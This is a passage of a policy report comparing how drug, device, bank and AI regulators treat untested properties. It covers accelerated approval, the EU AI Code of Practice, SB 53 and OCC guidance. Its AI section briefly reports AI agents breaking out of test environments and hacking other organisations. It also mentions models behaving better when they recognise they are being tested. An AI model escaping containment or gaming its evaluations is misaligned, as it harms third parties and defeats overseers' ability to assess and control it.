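| Heartburn drug with the longer record | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The explanations changed a fair number of choices, and adding advice had no further effect. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that nondirective explanations worked as well as directive ones. A regulator can therefore explain why a gap matters and leave the decision to the reader.

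However, participants could easily act on what they read because a drug with better evidence was available. Someone considering a drug with accelerated approval may have no such alternative.

### Which wordings worked

In 2015 Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the word "breakthrough" on 597 Americans recruited online. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* describes the five versions of their text. One gave only the facts about an invented drug, another called it "promising", and a third called it a "breakthrough". The other two gave explanations. The tentative one used the FDA's label wording, that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials, and the definitive one changed "may be" to "is".

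According to LabMedica, 31% of those who read "breakthrough" wrongly believed that the drug was "proven to save lives". The share was 16% with the tentative explanation and 10% with the definitive one. The FDA's wording therefore corrects some false beliefs. The firmer verb may help further, but with only about 120 people in each group, the difference between 16% and 10% could easily be due to chance.

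People seem to learn much less from a warning about a drug's legal status. *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences* (Craven, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,597 people who had been treated for cancer. Respondents read a disclaimer from a bill that would create a new kind of conditional approval. It stated that the drug "has not received full approval" and that the approval could be withdrawn at short notice. Afterwards, 56% still believed that researchers had extensively tested whether the drug worked, and 58% believed that it would control their cancer.

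Chen and colleagues had no comparison group, so the disclaimer may have lowered these figures somewhat. But the disclaimer leaves readers to infer that a drug without full approval has weaker evidence behind it, and most evidently didn't.

In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla tested statements about the evidence itself. In May 2025, 1,105 American adults were asked to imagine being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. They read a table of the benefits and risks of a new drug, which was modelled on a real drug with accelerated approval, and said whether they would take it. Each then read one of five statements about a gap in the evidence and answered again.

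Overall, the share likely to take the drug fell from 67% to 57%. It fell most, by 14.6 percentage points, after a statement that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours and that it was unknown whether it "improves how patients feel or how long they live". A statement that patients might not notice any improvement lowered the share by 12 points. A statement that researchers had followed patients for only a short time lowered it by 5 points, which could have been chance. The two most effective statements were about things the reader would care about, whereas the length of a study may seem like a technical detail.

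No group answered twice without reading about the weakness in the evidence, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. Cherla's odds ratio implies that about 167 people turned against the drug and about 56 turned towards it despite reading about the weakness, so some answers were probably close to guesses.

The FDA has compared plain and technical wording on a website for an invented cancer drug. Its *Experimental Study of an Accelerated Approval Disclosure* (2019) planned for 633 participants in the main experiment. Some saw no disclosure. Others read the technical language of a doctor's label, with phrases such as "response rate" and "has not been established". The rest read in plain language that the drug had returned blood counts to normal, but that "we currently do not know" if it helps people live longer or feel better.

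The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022) reports a preliminary finding that the plain version of the disclosure helped people understand the approval, though understanding was low overall. The full results were slow to appear, and the FDA's *Research Pending Peer Review and Publication* still listed the experiment in June 2026. Doctors strongly preferred nontechnical disclosures in all three of the FDA's experiments on adverts for cancer drugs, according to its *Completed Research Projects*.

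Companies have often used harder language or disclosed nothing. *Disclosing Accelerated Approval on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* examined 26 sites for drugs that had accelerated approval in 2016. Nineteen mentioned the accelerated approval, and only 13 of those stated that the clinical benefit was unknown. According to the FDA, 79% of the disclosures used at least some medical language.

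### Where to put the statement

American Medical News (2011) reports that Woloshin and Schwartz want explanations to appear prominently in the doctor's label, the patient information and advertisements. The FDA's website experiment varied the size, colour and position of the disclosure, but the preliminary result covers only the wording.

The best evidence on where to put a disclosure comes from four FDA experiments on very short online adverts, such as sponsored search results. Few participants clicked the link for more information the first time they saw the advert. Participants were more likely to recognise a serious risk if it was in the advert itself. These experiments tested known risks, but there is little reason to expect people to click more often to find out what is unknown.

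When researchers asked people to look closely at the advert, those who saw a serious risk in it were less likely to click for the rest. A short statement should contain the most important gap, because many readers will read no further.

### What doctors do with a warning

Kesselheim and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to read one of four versions of a press release about Procampa, a fictional lung cancer drug approved because it shrank tumours. The table compares the version that gave only the facts with one that called the drug a breakthrough but warned that its effect on survival was unknown.

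| Doctors who agreed | Facts alone | With the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procampa improves survival | 64% | 50% |
| There is strong evidence that it benefits patients | 61% | 48% |
| They would suggest it to patients with late-stage lung cancer | 93% | 89% |

The warning corrected some doctors' beliefs, but half of those who read it still thought the drug improved survival. The warning had little or no effect on whether doctors would suggest the drug. Suggesting it anyway isn't necessarily a mistake, because patients with late-stage lung cancer may have few other options, and a doctor can suggest an unproven drug while being honest about the evidence.

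In another question, the same doctors chose between two new drugs that both met the legal definition of a breakthrough. The survey called one an "FDA-designated breakthrough drug" and described the other as having promising early results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms. Ninety-four percent chose the first drug. If only one of two companies declares a gap that both products share, that company may lose customers, so a rule that applies to everyone is fairer than relying on voluntary declarations.

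Even a doctor who understands the gap may not mention it. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024), in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, surveyed 509 American doctors, 39% of those invited. For accelerated approval, 69% thought patients should definitely be told when a drug's effect on a clinical endpoint is unknown. But of the roughly half who were asked what they usually told patients, only 50% said they mentioned that approval rested on a surrogate endpoint, and 52% that a required trial was still under way.

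These doctors may have described themselves too favorably. When the other half of the sample answered for the average doctor in their specialty, the figures dropped to 32% and 31%. Of the doctors who answered for themselves, 32% considered the use of a surrogate irrelevant to the discussion, and 18% said they didn't have the information.

Better labels might help that last group. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA told doctors about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in the trials of cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022.

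### Prescribing after a trial fails

Doctors respond more clearly when a trial has had a negative result. *Changes in Oncology Medication Use After Withdrawal of Accelerated Approval* (Hwang, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in *JAMA Oncology*, used insurance claims from 762,752 patients to study three drugs with four withdrawn cancer uses. All three stayed on sale for other diseases, so doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn uses.

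The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* reports that drug use rose in all four groups before the first negative results and fell afterwards. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, gives figures for three of the groups. The table shows the change in monthly use per million patients with the disease.

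| Drug and disease | Before the negative result | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | +16 | −28 |
| Idelalisib, follicular lymphoma | +52 | −63 |
| Romidepsin, peripheral T-cell lymphoma | +86 | −344 |

These data record real prescribing, so they are stronger evidence of behaviour than the hypothetical choices. They don't show that doctors alone caused the fall. Hwang and colleagues note that insurers may have stopped paying, and the study couldn't separate the effect of the trial results from the effects of other events. All the patients had commercial insurance, and the romidepsin estimate is very imprecise.

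By comparison, the declared gap seems to have deterred doctors very little while the trials were running. Parikh and colleagues found that nearly all the rise in prescribing came before conversion to regular approval. If many doctors had been waiting for the missing evidence, prescribing should have risen more after conversion.

A quick response to a failed trial also comes too late for patients already treated. The negative trial results that Hwang and colleagues studied appeared between one and more than nine years after approval. RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal* describes research on three drugs that lost approvals for various cancers after failed trials. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients had received one of these drugs instead of standard care.

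Companies may also keep promoting a drug after its trial fails. *Industry promotion of oncology drugs with accelerated approval that failed confirmatory trials* (2025) found that payments mostly fell but continued for some drugs until the drugs left the market. Payments for the blood cancer drug belantamab mafodotin averaged about $152,000 a month in the year before the negative results, and still averaged $119,000 a month between the results and the drug's withdrawal.

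### Whether warnings frighten people away

When the FDA proposed more research on website disclosures, a commenter objected that the words "we currently do not know" could oversimplify a drug's benefits and discourage patients from getting treatment they need. An earlier commenter wanted the statement about unknown outcomes removed. The FDA responded by designing a study of 400 people that compares disclosures with and without that statement.

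Declaring a gap has had moderate effects in the experiments so far. In Cherla's experiment, 57% of people would still take the drug after reading about a gap, and doctors in the Procampa experiment were almost as willing to suggest it. In the 2011 trial, the explanations mainly led people to choose a drug with better evidence.

Some people who decline an unproven drug will miss a treatment that works. The Hospitalist reports that more than half of cancer drugs with confirmatory trial data don't lengthen life or improve its quality. In Cherla's experiment, ten in every hundred people changed their minds. If the same rate applied to the drug in that experiment, fewer than five of those ten would have given up a real benefit. The others would have avoided the side effects and hospital visits of a drug that wouldn't have helped them.

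Many patients also seem willing to wait longer for a drug in exchange for more certainty about its benefit. *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* (Forrest, 2024) reports an experiment with about 870 adults who had experienced cancer themselves or through someone close to them. According to the healthcare company Evolent, they would wait around 16 months for moderate certainty that a drug lengthens life. People with a worse prognosis were less willing to wait. The 30 women with breast cancer similarly found uncertainty most acceptable when a patient had no other treatment. A patient who turns down a drug after learning about a gap may therefore be acting on a considered preference. In Cherla's study, 91% of participants thought that uncertainties should always be communicated.

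These experiments can't show how often a warning would change a real patient's treatment. Most participants were only imagining the decision, and they answered within minutes of reading the statement. The women with breast cancer relied heavily on their doctors' advice, so a warning might have less effect if the doctor recommended the drug, or more if the doctor repeated it.

Another worry is that admitting ignorance will make people distrust the regulator. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review, reports that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in a particular number but may not harm trust in its source. It suggests making gaps visible, for example by leaving a cell empty in a standard table of a drug's effects. A patient who saw survival listed with no result beside it would know to ask the doctor about it.

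## What the drug, device and banking cases have in common and where they differ

Regulators usually ask for more than disclosure of an evidence gap. The table compares what else they ask for and what happens if the evidence falls short. Confirmatory trials and Animal Rule studies have their own rows, although they are legally post-marketing requirements too.

| Regime | Kind of gap | Who writes it down | Demand in exchange | Deadline | Who checks | If the evidence fails or never comes |
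| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US accelerated approval | Untested | Company, on a label the FDA approves | Confirmatory trial | Set by the day of approval | FDA, from reports about every 180 days | FDA can withdraw the approval, which otherwise stands |
| EU conditional authorisation | Untested | EMA and Commission, in the authorisation | Specific obligations | One for each obligation | EMA, every year | Commission can revoke or refuse renewal, or EMA can ask for more data |
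| EU exceptional circumstances | Unverifiable | Company, in its application | Yearly review, sometimes with further studies | None for closing the gap | EMA, every year | Authorisation stands unless new evidence changes the balance |
| US Animal Rule | Unverifiable until an emergency | Company, in information for patients | Plan for a study in an emergency | None | FDA | FDA can withdraw after a failed or neglected study; with no emergency, approval stands |
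| Other US post-marketing requirements | Untested | FDA, in a letter and a public database | Study of safety or of use in children | Yes | FDA, from yearly reports | FDA may change the label after a bad result; late studies mostly bring letters |
| US post-marketing commitments | Untested | Company and FDA, in writing | Study the company has agreed to | Yes | FDA, from yearly reports | No penalty for a missing study |
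| US humanitarian devices | Untested, sometimes unverifiable in practice | Company, in wording set by regulation | Probable benefit, limits on use and profit | None, unless the FDA orders a study | FDA and a hospital committee | FDA can narrow or withdraw the approval, which otherwise stands |
| EU bank credit models | Part repairable, part unverifiable | Bank, in its model records | Higher risk estimate, plus repairs | For repairs the ECB orders | Bank's validators, then supervisors | Higher estimate continues; ECB can revoke permission |
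| US bank models used before validation | Untested | Bank | Warnings to users, limits on use | None | Bank's validators, then examiners | No criticism for ignoring the guidance alone |

No regulator sets a deadline for evidence about an unverifiable property, because nobody can run the study that would provide it. The FDA says Animal Rule studies will remain "pending indefinitely" unless there is an emergency, and it counts them as on schedule. The EU instead reviews medicines with this kind of evidence gap every year, and banks must keep adding a margin for estimation error.

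The lack of a deadline for finishing validation is harder to justify for American bank models than for humanitarian devices. A humanitarian device may have too few patients for a large trial, but a bank that starts using a model early because of an urgent business need can usually finish validating it later.

### Starting the research before approval

Companies get answers sooner when the follow-up study is already running at approval, and this seems to hold for bad results as well as good ones. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined 31 withdrawn cancer indications in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. The second figure comes from only about a dozen indications, whose times varied widely. The FDA's medians, which combine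 conversions and withdrawals, are 3.1 and 7.3 years, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA panel to consider strategies for timely completion*.

Some of the difference comes from the late start. Trials that weren't running at approval typically took about a year and a half to begin, more than half of the 2.8-year difference in conversion times that Tibau and colleagues found. A rule requiring an early start should save this time regardless of the drug's quality.

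The rest of the difference may come from the drugs themselves, because companies may start trials early for the drugs they trust most. Combining the two studies by Tibau's group shows that companies had started the confirmatory trial by the time of approval for 81 of the 102 indications that later converted (79%), compared with 19 of the 31 later withdrawn (61%). An early trial can't make a drug work, so a real link between early trials and conversion would suggest that better drugs tend to get earlier trials. But the link was no longer statistically significant once Tibau, Cliff and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons.

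There is firmer evidence that promising drugs convert sooner. Tibau and colleagues rated the original trials on a European scale of clinical benefit. Drugs with a low rating took a median of 3.8 years to convert, compared with 2.4 for the others. The FDA gives priority review to treatments that could improve outcomes in serious conditions. Drugs that had received it took 2.9 years, compared with 5.1 for those that had not.

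These figures are all for cancer drugs. Paediatric studies, which companies often start only after approval for adults, have the worst record of delay. That is consistent with the same pattern, but these studies may also be harder to run. Makena's trial started early and still recruited slowly, so an early start isn't enough by itself.

### Removing an approval that stands by default

An American accelerated approval continues until somebody acts to end it. Among approvals from 1992 to 2001 that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. For those from 2002 to 2011, it was 9.7 years. The two groups together included only 18 withdrawals.

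Even a failed trial may not end an approval. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight non-cancer indications with a failed confirmatory trial. Only one lost its approval because of the failure, more than 11 years after the FDA granted it. Three others converted to regular approval after different trials showed a benefit, so keeping a drug approved after one failed trial isn't always a mistake.

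Cancer drugs have left the market more often. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that the four withdrawn uses Hwang and colleagues studied stayed approved for between one month and almost four years after the first negative results. Of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau, Cliff and colleagues studied, nine were for missing confirmatory data, so a company can lose an approval without a negative result. Most of the withdrawals were recent, and the FDA's tougher attitude from 2021 probably contributed.

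It is less certain that the legal default causes slow removal. FDA's *Project Confirm* lists "built-in time limits to verify benefit" among the differences between the American pathway and those elsewhere. Yet Translarna's EU authorisation had to be renewed every year, and it still lasted more than ten years. One case can't show that the default makes no difference, but it shows that a time limit achieves little if the regulator keeps renewing.

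Banks have more reason than American drug companies to act on a declared evidence gap. A bank under an ECB limitation needs extra capital for as long as it does nothing, while a drug company can keep selling its drug until the FDA intervenes.

### Publishing the status of each study

Without public records, outsiders would struggle to tell a late study from one that isn't yet due. The FDA must also assign start and completion dates to the studies when it reviews its backlog each year.

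Publication has not ended the delays. In fiscal 2024, 30% of open requirements were off schedule, and after seventeen annual reviews the FDA still listed 18 studies from the old backlog as delayed. The public record is also incomplete because some companies don't send their yearly reports.

Even so, publishing the status of studies may have reduced delays. None of the research described here compares similar studies with and without a public record, so nobody knows how many would have been late without one. A public record probably helps most when someone can act on it. The FDA's letters about late paediatric studies, for example, seem to have achieved little while the agency couldn't seek fines for the delays.

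### Charging for the gap

A bank supervisor can make a gap costly for a bank before anyone has closed it. When the ECB issues a decision on a model, any limitation it imposes applies immediately, while the bank may have a year or more to fix the problems. In the ECB's review of internal models, roughly a third of the obligations it placed on banks had deadlines of more than 18 months. For the median bank, the limitations and approved model changes lowered the ratio of its highest-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets by about half a percentage point.

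The ECB could estimate the combined effect of the limitations and approved changes in advance, but not the effect of the obligations. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that this effect depends on how each bank chooses to meet them. Drug regulators face a similar uncertainty when they accept a promised study.

But "immediately" means from the date of the decision. The ECB launched its review in 2016 and was still issuing decisions in 2021. A bank's own margin of conservatism can take effect sooner because the bank adds it when it makes the estimate, but the EBA's guidelines for calculating it, published in November 2017, applied only from January 2021.

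A charge also doesn't guarantee better evidence, because it can be cheaper for a bank to keep the margin than to repair its records. Charges are hard to set consistently, as the EBA has found with banks' margins for estimation error.

Drug regulators have nothing quite like this. In the United States and the EU, a company can be fined for breaking its promise to complete a study, but it pays nothing while the study is on schedule. Insurers could come closer to charging for the evidence gap itself. Tibau and colleagues suggest linking payment for a drug to the deadline for its confirmatory study, and argue that prices should reflect clinical benefit, especially while that benefit is uncertain.

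Suppose a drug would normally earn $200 million a year, and insurers pay 10% less until a trial confirms its benefit. The company would lose $20 million a year from the first day of sales, so finishing the trial two years earlier would be worth $40 million. This would give the company a reason to hurry if it expected a good result, but a company that expected a bad one would still have a reason to delay, because a failed trial could cost it the other $180 million a year. The discount would also do nothing for a patient harmed by the drug, whereas a bank's extra capital can absorb the loss if its model is wrong.

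### Why the regimes can't be ranked

Drug regulators have the most influence before a product goes on sale, when they can refuse it. Bank supervisors also approve models, but they keep inspecting the same bank for years and can raise its capital requirement when they find a fault. Bank supervisors are now relying more on those later checks. A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) describes a change that let euro-area banks, from 1 October, introduce major changes to credit models shortly after submitting a complete application, provided their internal control staff first confirm that the model complies with the rules. Copying this arrangement for drugs would be risky without similarly close supervision afterwards.

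Banks also learn more from ordinary use of their models, because they can compare the defaults a model predicted with those that occurred. A doctor who gives a patient a cancer drug sees how long the patient lives, but not how long they would have lived without it. Finding that out usually takes a randomised trial. Banks have less of this advantage with loans to governments and large banks, which hardly ever default.

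Humanitarian devices hardly fit into a comparison of completion rates, because most of them may have no overdue study only because the FDA never required one. Even the large randomised trial of Wingspan was not a condition of its exemption.

Even where regulators do demand studies, they and researchers count different things:

- Of the accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022, 61% had converted to regular approval by August 2024. This shows how often the FDA was satisfied that a drug worked.
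- Companies had fulfilled 35% of the American requirements from fiscal 2018 by September 2024. This shows how often they did the research, whatever the result.
- In the EMA's ten-year report, 71% of specific obligations had no deadline extension. This shows how often the original date stayed in place, not whether the company met it.

These figures don't show that the EMA runs the best system, especially since a regulator can raise its completion rate by asking for easier studies. The FDA warns that even comparing its own on-schedule figures from one year to the next can mislead, because new studies join the list and finished ones leave it.

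## What AI rules require to be declared

A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, so the regulator decides whether an evidence gap is tolerable. Most AI models need no approval before release. A developer can state that it hasn't tested some property and release the model the same day, usually without needing anyone else's agreement.

AI rules also divide responsibility between companies. A provider develops an AI model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. Suppose a bank answers customers' questions with a chatbot that a software company built on a model from OpenAI. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the chatbot, and the bank is the deployer. OpenAI may have tested the model thoroughly without knowing what the bank's customers will ask, and the bank, which knows its customers, may never see the test results. Most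 of the new rules apply to providers, and some of the most detailed declarations go to an authority, not to deployers.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or an AI acting outside human control. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show they meet these duties. Expert groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake worked on its safety and security chapter.

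Signing is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, a provider sets risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must then add a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or people get round the safeguards.

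Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 38%. Outside testers with better tools scored 8 points higher than the provider did on earlier models, and planned upgrades might add another 6 points. The provider would add both margins, treat the model as if it had scored 52%, and apply the safeguards.

The margin of conservatism in EU banking is similar, but a bank must quantify each part of it and hold capital against the result. The Code requires only that the safety margin be "appropriate", and lets providers express risk estimates in words such as "moderate". Two providers with the same test results could therefore choose very different margins.

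The provider explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Measures 7.2 and 7.3 require the report to include:

- why the provider considers the risks acceptable, with details of its safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
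- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- the limitations of the safeguards;
- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The conditions under which the justification would fail are especially useful. For example, a provider might consider a model safe to release because it can't carry out a long cyberattack without expert help. That justification could fail if someone connects the model to specialised hacking tools. Stating this condition would give officials something specific to watch for, unlike a general warning that "risks may change".

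The statement about safeguards can reveal gaps that the safeguards create. The Code's example is training a model on instances of bad behaviour, which can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A provider that reported only a fall in bad behaviour after such training would omit an important reason to doubt the result.

But the measures on the Model Report don't require the provider to list the tests it didn't run. If it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons only in English, it must report the English results and describe the test, but it doesn't have to say that the model wasn't tested in other languages. An official could work this out from the description, but only if they thought to check which languages were tested.

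The Code comes closer to requiring such a list in two other places. A provider must justify running its tests without an independent outsider, and after a serious incident it must record which required information it doesn't yet have. A similar rule could in principle apply to Model Reports.

### Keeping the declaration up to date

Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the case for release. This could be an incident or near miss, a new tool that makes the model more capable, a change in how people use the model, or a development that casts doubt on the earlier tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might qualify because the model may then behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

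If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For unexpected events, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. The EU reviews conditionally authorised medicines less often, once a year, but their authorisation lapses if the company doesn't apply to renew it. An AI model whose report is late stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

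The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but can omit the detailed test results and the limits of the safeguards. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see much of the evidence behind those reasons.

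Deployers may see much less. The provider must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the Code of Practice doesn't specifically require it to include the safety margin or the conditions under which the case for release would fail. Both may therefore be withheld evidence for the bank with the chatbot.

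### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The power to commission evaluations matters most for untested properties, because the office can have someone run a test the provider left out. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules for these evaluations, which entered into force on 10 August.

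So far, the office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the topics included how much access providers give to external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

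The AI Office has since focused on two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings in these cases that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

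The incidents exposed a timing problem. Whether a test environment can contain a model matters most before release, but a Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. The AI Act also exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers events during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission is still asking questions, so providers have no ruling yet on how large a safety margin should be or how fully they must describe their uncertainties.

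### Instructions for high-risk systems

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, the level of accuracy the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's health, safety or rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people.

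Suppose a provider has tested its recruitment software only on applicants under 50. It must report the accuracy it measured, but it is less clear whether it must also say that the software is untested on older applicants. A regulator could argue that their applications are a foreseeable circumstance that might reduce accuracy. The provider could reply that it has no evidence of a problem, which would be true because it hasn't tested for one. A table of results by age in the instructions would make the gap obvious, because the row for older applicants would be empty.

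Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it performs and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think using it as instructed could endanger people, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. When a high-risk system of this kind helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so, but doesn't have to tell them what is unknown about the system. An older job applicant might learn that software had assessed the application without learning that nobody had tested the software on people of that age.

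These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, many deployers will have to get this information through their contracts.

Some related duties already apply. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on these models information about the models' capabilities and limitations. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. That notice is clear, but it doesn't cover how well the chatbot has been tested.

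### State laws and the White House accord

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest models and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These higher-revenue developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

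SB 53 doesn't require a developer to state that a property is untested, but a reader can sometimes infer it. If a developer's framework commits it to testing for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks, and its report on a new model covers only biology and hacking, a reader can easily see that the loss-of-control test is missing. The developer may also have broken the law, because it can face a penalty for not following its own framework. The risk of a penalty gives a cautious developer a reason to promise fewer tests.

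SB 53 deals more directly with withheld evidence. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that declared a model free of such risks without running any relevant test could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

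Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act mainly covers what developers have done to manage severe risks, and it doesn't require them to list what they left untested. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't itself repeal them.

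At the federal level, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

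Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might well discover that a company had skipped an important test and tell its board, but customers would not learn what is missing through controls, audits and board oversight alone. The January standards could require companies to declare untested properties, which would give auditors something definite to check.

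### The OCC's framework for examining banks

American bank examiners have begun to look more closely at deployers. The April 2026 model risk guidance, SR 26-2, left out generative and agentic AI. The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, sets out a framework that the agency's examiners can use for those systems. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the framework covers ordinary customer-service chatbots as well as more powerful systems.

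The framework begins with a system's purpose and the actions the bank permits it to take. A precise description of these also makes clear what the system is not for. For example, a bank might permit a chatbot to explain how to dispute a payment but not to recommend investments. The bank would then have less need to test the quality of the chatbot's investment advice, provided it had checked that the chatbot refuses to give any.

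The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, closer human oversight and tighter limits on what the system can do on its own.

As with other purchased models, a vendor might not show the bank how it trained or tested a system. The framework groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit, all of which are meant to provide evidence that the controls keep working. Without the vendor's help, the bank's tests may miss a problem the vendor already knows about.

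The framework is guidance for examiners, who "may" use it, and isn't binding on banks. The OCC describes its considerations as illustrative and expects to revise them regularly. A bank doesn't have to list the properties of its AI systems that it hasn't tested, or tell customers about them. But an examiner can ask why a bank let an agent move money before anyone had tested how it handles a fraudulent request, and a bank without a documented answer may struggle to justify that decision.

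### AI in medical devices

Regulators generally don't approve AI systems before they are sold, but the FDA reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. Its reviewers can ask for more evidence, narrow a device's approved use or reject the device.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that a device's labelling explain how the device uses AI, what data it needs, how well it performed in tests and what its known limitations are. Those limitations can include a lack of evidence. If a company trained a model on very few patients with an unusual form of a disease, users should know that it may not work well for such patients. Such a warning is close to declaring an untested property, and a doctor can act on it by checking whether a patient has the unusual form.

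The FDA can also agree in advance to changes in a device's software. Congress gave it this power in the December 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

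Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke on scans from two brands of scanner, and it wants to add a third. The company could promise in its plan to test the software on 500 scans from the new brand and to release the update only if the software misses no more than 5% of strokes. If the update fails, doctors keep the old version. Extending the software to children would be outside the plan and would normally need a new application.

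Unlike in accelerated approval, the company has to pass the agreed test before patients depend on the new feature, so a late test delays the release instead of leaving patients exposed to the evidence gap for longer. This approach suits changes that a company can foresee and test. It would be harder to use for a device built on another company's general-purpose model, because that company might change the model for its own reasons, and the device maker might have to keep using a fixed version.

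### Results, limitations and missing tests

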